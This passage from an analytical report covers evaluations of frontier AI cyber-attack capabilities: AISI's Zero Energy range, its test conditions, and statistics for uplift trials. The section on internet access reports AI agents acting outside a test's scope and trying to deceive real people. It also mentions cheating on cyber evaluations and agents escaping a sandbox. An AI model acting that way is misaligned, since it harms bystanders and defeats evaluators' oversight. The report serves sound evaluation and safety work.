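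The designers also could not estimate a person's time by adding up the steps of a route they did not know about. They could study the Astra models' routes and estimate how long a person would take to follow them, but that would leave out the time needed to find a route, which is probably much of the work.

### How the conditions affected the result

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' abilities on this range, since a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might have produced faster or cheaper solutions. But the range lacked some of the obstacles an attacker would face in a real company, so the models could succeed less often against real networks than they did here.

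AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The results are therefore a better guide to what someone could do after bypassing them, or with an equally capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), than to what an ordinary customer could do. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's finding that they trail frontier models by four to six months.

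**Human defenders.** Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts or remove an intruder, so the slower model looks as dangerous as the faster one. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack in each hour. A 15.4-hour attack would then escape about 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time. Duration is not the only factor, since an agent that tried to avoid detection might take longer but be harder to notice. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not show a model could evade a capable security team.

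AISI switched off several Windows security features, including Credential Guard, because they worked poorly inside the simulated machines. Credential Guard protects certain login secrets even when an attacker controls the computer that holds them. It might have slowed or stopped the agents if they relied on stealing such secrets, but otherwise might have made little difference. AISI could test this by repeating some runs on physical machines with the features on. The range also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so flaws that a careful company would have fixed by November may have remained open.

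The agents were supposed to begin outside the internal network, but a router misconfiguration let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an attacker had already got in.

The mistake removed a stage from the attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra had only a 50% chance of getting through that stage, and always succeeded afterwards, it would have solved about 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12. AISI's result can't be used to estimate the true chance. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, so the attack was plausible, but AISI had meant to test a different one. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

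The mistake has less effect on the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol seems likely to have had the same advantage, and it still failed while both Astra models succeeded. Sol might have done better or worse with the intended start, but the gap between the models was already as wide as possible.

Some of the other simplifications could have made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in large organisations. It also had no cloud services, which many companies use to run and protect their systems. Making the range more realistic could therefore raise or lower the success rate.

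### What a human arm would need

AISI did not measure how much either Astra model would help a human attacker. Adding people to the existing test would not be enough, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range every time without human help. If 2 of 10 professionals succeeded without AI and all 10 succeeded with GPT-6.2 Astra, the uplift would be 80 percentage points, but the professionals could have got the same result by starting the agent and leaving it alone. To learn what the professionals added, researchers would have to compare time and cost, or use a harder range.

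GPT-5.6 Sol might be a more informative choice. It failed every run alone, so if professionals succeeded while directing it, their direction would have been decisive. A trial could randomly assign professionals to work without AI, with Sol, or with an Astra model, and also run the agents alone again.

The participants would need experience of attacking company networks. Most novices would probably fail without AI, so testing them without it would show only that the range is too hard for them. Even professionals would need several days. If ten people worked for 40 hours each at a hypothetical $150 an hour, one arm would cost $60,000. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000.

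AISI could save time by starting some participants partway through, with control of one internal machine. Every participant and agent would need a fresh copy of the corrected range, the same starting information and comparable tools. AISI would also have to vet the people in the AI arms, because they would use a model without its usual safeguards.

### The cost of internet access

Cutting a range off from the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, because real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up recent flaws. For this reason, AISI generally left internet access on in its cyber tests until the summer of 2026.

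On 28 July, AISI discovered that some agents had used that access against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, including attempts to deceive people. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and found no evidence that the actions had caused real-world harm. It attributed the lack of serious consequences partly to the caution of the people targeted.

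Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 9 in 43 figure is not a precise rate for Mythos 5 because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used. RAND had a similar problem when one agent built on another's work on a shared target, but resetting a target is much easier than removing everything an agent has posted online.

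AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the sandbox. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one prompt told the agent to compromise three connected networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

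AISI announced three changes in response:

- **Internet access:** Evaluators now have to justify it for each test, and AISI is adding finer controls over what agents in its ranges can reach.
- **Monitoring:** AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the test while the agent is still running. Its security team had found the July activity through general network monitoring, after the actions had taken place.
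- **Evaluation design:** Designers should assume that an agent may exceed its instructions and limit the possible consequences in advance. They should also check that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works.

On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The NCSC supports live oversight. In a statement about that summer's incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

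The third change is difficult to apply to a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route to check. Designers would have to accept that the task might be impossible, a condition that AISI thinks can push agents to act outside the test. AISI ran Zero Energy offline. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that it also monitored the models separately to keep them within the test's limits. These precautions matter more when nobody knows whether an acceptable solution exists.

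### Comparing offline results with earlier ones

AISI describes progress since April as "striking", and the move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is good evidence for that. But the ranges differ in several ways, probably including internet access. If being offline made Zero Energy harder, the comparison understates the improvement. The comparison could also overstate the improvement if agents in the earlier tests wasted time online.

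Agents with internet access can also find help that makes a success less meaningful, such as a published solution or material left by another run. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although cheating does not always require the internet. Turning the internet off removes some opportunities to cheat and makes repeated runs more independent, but it also prevents legitimate research.

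AISI could measure the effect of internet access by running the same model on the same range with and without it, using live monitoring in both cases. If the success rate fell from 60% online to 40% offline, AISI would need roughly 95 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the number of steps completed would probably require fewer runs. Online runs would carry some risk, and AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

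A safer compromise is to copy documentation and software packages into the sandbox before the test. The copy has to be kept entirely inside the sandbox, because even a narrow connection to the outside can fail. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI test in which agents escaped through an unknown flaw in the system that supplied software packages. It also argues that evaluators should record the configuration of every run, so they can identify the affected results if they later find a mistake. The record would also show which results to compare when internet rules change.

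A copied library cannot reproduce an attack that depends on deceiving employees. AISI would have to simulate the employees too, and the result would then depend on how easily the simulated employees fell for it.

Web access also affects human baselines. If AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones assumes a person with ordinary web access, comparing it with an offline agent puts the agent at a disadvantage. Taking the web away from the person would make the tools equal but leave the person worse equipped than a real attacker. A trial could compare people and agents using the same copied library, then add a second group of people with normal web access to estimate what an attacker could do without AI. This second group could agree to stay within the test's limits, but their browsing would also need monitoring.

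## What a single trial can and cannot support

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke into one browser and one operating system in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts. Neither result is enough to show that these models can break into well-defended companies, because that conclusion combines several claims that each need their own evidence.

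| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It happened once | One verified success, with a record of what the person and the AI each did |
| It happens at some rate on this target | Repeated independent attempts, including every failure |
| It happens on other targets | Attempts on many targets, selected by a stated rule |
| It happens with other users | Several users from the group in question |
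| It happens with other models | New tests of those models, or proof that a cheaper test predicts the result |
| It happens against defended real systems | Tests against active defenders, or records of real attacks |

A study can provide evidence for a strong claim and still leave weaker ones open. Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on a live university network, where it found serious flaws. That is evidence about real systems, but they scored only one run of each configuration, all on the same network.

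Uplift claims need more evidence at every level, because they also require a matching set of attempts without AI.

### How often it happens on one target

The lower end of a 95% interval is the lowest success rate reasonably compatible with the result. In the "exact" method, it is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in *n* independent attempts is *p*ⁿ, so the lower bound for that result is the *p* at which *p*ⁿ = 0.025. This gives 2.5% for one success in one attempt and about 74% for 12 in 12.

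| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |

A single success proves that the attack is possible but gives very little information about how often it would work. If researchers made ten attempts and published only the one success, even a lower bound of 2.5% would be too high.

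These intervals apply only to the same target, model, harness and budget. They also assume that the runs are independent, which is false if one agent can use what another left behind, as happened in RAND's follow-up.

Rare successes may still be important, because a determined attacker will keep trying. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that the attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs about 100 people. That seems too few. If each person had a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Researchers would need 299 people to raise that chance to 95%.

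### Why repeated runs are not a sample of targets

Suppose a model can always break into 40% of company networks and never into the rest. If researchers pick one network at random and run the model on it 12 times, they have a 40% chance of seeing a perfect score. Another thousand runs on that network would not show whether the model can break into others. For a claim about networks in general, the 12 runs count as one success on one network, so the lower bound on the success rate falls to 2.5%. Even this bound assumes that the network was chosen at random, whereas AISI built Zero Energy itself.

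In practice, results on the same target are usually similar but not identical. If researchers make *m* attempts on each of *k* targets, their results contain about as much information as this number of independent attempts:

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how similar results on the same target are, from 0 (no more similar than results on different targets) to 1 (always the same). With 10 targets, 12 attempts on each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 120 attempts give only as much information as about 18 independent ones. One attempt on each of 120 targets would give 120 independent attempts. A few repeats on each target still help distinguish a hard target from bad luck.

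The choice of targets also affects what a trial can support. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which would give an interval of about 32% to 45% for its solve rate if the challenges were a random sample from some larger set. Nobody has a list of all the world's systems to sample from, but researchers could define a narrower set, such as every open-source web server above a certain number of users, and draw targets from it at random.

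Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to generalise from safe tasks to dangerous ones that nobody can ethically test. Researchers would describe each task on several dimensions and check whether results on one task predict results on similar tasks. The proposed threshold is that predictions explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks not used to develop them. Predictions that meet this threshold could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers could not check them on the dangerous task itself.

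Results can differ considerably even between related tasks. Gupta and colleagues tested AI help with planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological ones. A reader who saw only the radiological result might have expected uplift in all four.

### Why one expert is not enough

Suppose an expert working with an AI breaks into a target in 10 hours. An exceptional expert might have needed 12 hours alone, and an ordinary one 60. The AI would have saved 2 hours in the first case and 50 in the second, but the recorded result would be 10 hours in both. More AI-assisted attacks by the same expert would not show how much time the AI saved, because every result would combine the same person's skill with the same tool.

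If the expert also attacks some similar targets without AI, researchers can estimate how much AI helps that person. They need several experts to learn how much it helps experts in general. The formula for repeated attempts applies to people too, so 12 attacks by one expert provide much less evidence about experts in general than one attack by each of 12 experts.

### How many people a trial needs

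A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about this many people:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

RAND measured an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices on its easiest attack chain. If 20% of novices would have succeeded without AI and 38% with it, a trial would need about 96 novices in each arm to detect the difference. RAND had 157 participants, novices and technical participants combined. A trial with 39 novices in each arm would have had about a 43% chance of detecting that difference.

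Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 39 people per arm, the measured uplift has to be roughly 20 points to reach significance, so the trial can detect a true 18-point uplift only when chance makes it look larger.

Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, partly because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They would keep the 5% level but require at least 95% power. For the same 18-point effect, the two proposals need almost the same number of people:

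| Standard | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% significance, 80% power | 96 |
| 0.5% significance, 80% power | 163 |
| 5% significance, 95% power | 159 |
| 0.5% significance, 95% power | 242 |

The disagreement matters more once a trial has results. If a trial finds uplift with a p-value of 0.02, the result counts as a warning under Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, while *Principles and Guidelines* considers weaker results like this suggestive. A developer can reasonably tighten safeguards on suggestive evidence, since it can loosen them later. A general claim that other research will build on should meet the stricter standard.

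Vaccaro and colleagues would plan the sample around the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase in success. The absolute size of that increase depends on the baseline. At 95% power, a trial would need about 77 people per arm to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, and about 467 per arm to detect a rise from 1% to 5%. If 20% of people succeed without AI, a fivefold increase would require everyone to succeed with it. It would be clearer to set the smallest important effect in percentage points and state the expected baseline.

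First estimates also tend to be too high. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that effects in replications are typically less than half the original size. A replication designed to detect 9 points instead of 18 would need about 355 people per arm.

Splitting the participants reduces power further. The table assumes 96 people per arm and the same 18-point uplift from a 20% baseline in every group and on every task.

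| Comparison | People per arm | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one task | 96 | 80% |
| One of two equal skill tiers | 48 | 51% |
| One tier on one task, if each person does one of three tasks | 16 | 21% |

If everyone attempts all three tasks, each comparison within a tier still has 48 people per arm. But that makes six comparisons, and a standard correction for the added risk of false positives would cut the power of each from 51% to about 26%.

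It is even harder to show that one tier gains more than the other. Each tier's estimate comes from half the people, so its variance (the square of its standard error) is twice that of the whole-trial estimate. Subtracting one tier's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the whole-trial estimate. Detecting an 18-point difference between tiers would therefore take about 384 people per arm, and detecting the 13-point gap between RAND's novices and technical participants would take about 740.

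*Measuring skill-based uplift*, a paper from Los Alamos, argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense in uplift studies because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. In its pilot, three of the five people with AI completed a laboratory procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. The paper prefers detailed observations of how AI changes people's work. For example, an earlier version of its set-up repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

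Observations like this can explain why AI helps or fails, and a small study is often enough to collect them. But if a safety rule depends on how much AI raises the success rate, a developer also needs a reasonably precise estimate of that increase.

### What a null result supports

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how much a trial can establish when it finds no significant effect. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models and the internet, or the internet alone. The main endpoint was completing three laboratory tasks that together represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

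The measured difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 7. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. An increase of 15 points is therefore very unlikely under the trial's conditions, but the success rate could still have more than doubled with AI, because so few people succeeded without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for results like this. Researchers decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the biology researchers had set the limit at 10 percentage points, their result would have supported a claim that any uplift was smaller, but not if they had set it at a doubling of the success rate.

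The trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of people could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI under this estimate, with a range of about 15% to 52%. Using the same model, they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat.

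These estimates warrant caution. Participants chose which tasks to work on and had to complete some before starting others, so the researchers could not cleanly separate AI's effect on each task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who dropped out early in a task was missing from all its later steps.

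The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a trial cannot detect uplift if most of the control group succeeds. The risk is that almost nobody will complete them with AI either, which happened in the biology trial and on RAND's harder chains.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating such a result without exaggeration. For this trial, it would read roughly: among 153 novices over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 language models changed completion of the three core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to 7) compared with internet access alone. A claim about other people, tasks or models would need more evidence.

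### Biases in each direction

Weak elicitation, refusals and untrained users all make AI look less helpful than it could be. The biology researchers reduced refusals by using models without safety classifiers, and addressed the lack of training by giving everyone four hours of practice with language models. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out why an experiment had failed. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that low use was not the main problem. But this evidence is weak, because people who were stuck may have asked for the most help.

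When some people in the AI arm do not use the AI, the average uplift across the arm is smaller than the effect on those who do. Suppose AI adds 20 percentage points for the 60% who use it and nothing for the rest. Comparing everyone in the AI arm with everyone in the control arm gives an uplift of 12 points. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this comparison as the main result because it keeps the benefit of random assignment. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the 12 points by 0.6, the share who used the AI, which gives 20 points. Comparing only the users with the whole control arm would be less reliable, since people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways.

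Other choices make AI look more helpful. Researchers can pick self-contained targets that suit an agent, switch off safeguards that ordinary users would face, or publish only their best result. For example, suppose five trials, each with 39 people per arm, test an AI that has no effect on a task with a 20% success rate. The highest of the five measured uplifts would average about 10 percentage points.

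Selective reporting can also make AI look safer. A developer could publish the lowest of those five results, which would be about −10 points on average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if developers report only tests with safeguards on, the model may seem less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

Switching off safeguards can bias a trial's results, depending on which attacker the trial is meant to represent. Biases in opposite directions cannot be assumed to cancel out, because their sizes are usually unknown. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the biology trial writes that it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

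### How results age

The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the researchers published the results almost six months later. By METR's count, developers launched four frontier models during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end, so the result mostly describes models from the first half of 2025.

A trial's estimate is still valid for the models and people in the trial, but it becomes less useful for decisions about new models. Users change too, and one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse users' current performance with AI and the performance they would reach after several years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know how well experienced users would do, which a short trial cannot measure.

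The control group's result probably stays current for longer, because people without AI do not improve as quickly as the models do. METR's post describes the baseline for novice ability as one of the trial's main contributions. If researchers later gave 80 similar novices a new model and 20 completed the three tasks, comparing them with the 5 of 76 who succeeded without AI in 2025 would suggest an uplift of about 18 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 29. But some of that difference could come from changes in recruitment, equipment or search engines, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than a new trial with its own control group.

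The METR post proposes running detailed trials about every six months and using benchmarks to test the models released in between. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although the post says later trials should be quicker. The plan works best if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall downloaded copies.

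The post also argues that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. This is true if everyone in the AI arm can use every model, but the trial then measures only the models' combined effect. To learn how much each model helps, researchers would need an arm for each, and perhaps another 96 people for each model they add.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to estimate how the two are related. This would be quick, but there are few trials to learn from. With six trials and six benchmarks, a statistical model could fit the past results almost perfectly and still predict badly. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly every question right.

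The Los Alamos researchers propose using large human studies to find exactly which steps AI helps with, then building a benchmark around those steps. This seems more promising, because the benchmark would test steps where AI had helped real users. Researchers would still have to repeat the human study occasionally, since a new model might help with different steps.

### What a trial should disclose

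Existing checklists are long. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines, and *STREAM* has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, plus some preliminary advice on uplift studies. A reader who wants to know which claims a cyber trial can support needs at least the following:

1. **Attempts:** the number of targets, runs and related trials, including failures and unpublished work.
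2. **Targets:** how the researchers chose them, which protections were on, whether anyone was defending them, and whether solutions were public.
3. **People:** how many were in each arm, how the researchers recruited them, their skill with computers and with AI, and how many dropped out.
4. **AI access:** the exact models and dates, the harness, the safeguards, the computing budget and any training for users.
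5. **Comparison:** what the control group could use and how the researchers checked for unauthorised AI.
6. **Human contribution:** who directed the AI, every intervention and its reason, and active human time.
7. **Plan:** the main endpoint, the time limit and the smallest effect that would matter, with proof that the researchers fixed them before seeing the data.
8. **Results:** success counts for each arm, intervals for the uplift, and times and costs that include failed attempts.
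9. **Problems:** model updates, faulty tasks, shared material between runs and any other departure from the plan.
10. **Independence:** who paid, who supplied the models and who could delay or prevent publication.

Expert-supervised tests have no control group, but most of the list still applies to them. Researchers should also say when they did the work, so readers know how old the results are.

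Some of these details could help an attacker. *STREAM* recommends leaving sensitive information out of the public report, giving it to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. For a cyber trial, the researchers could withhold the name of an unpatched product but still report how many products they tested and how many attempts failed.

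A trial can be reported in detail and still be badly designed or contain mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that, where possible, researchers also share their data and code, have an independent party check them, and repeat the study with new participants. Paskov and colleagues similarly conclude that policy should be based on several studies with different designs. Repeating a trial with the same kind of novices on the same cyber range would reduce random error, but a trial with different people and targets would also test whether the result holds elsewhere.
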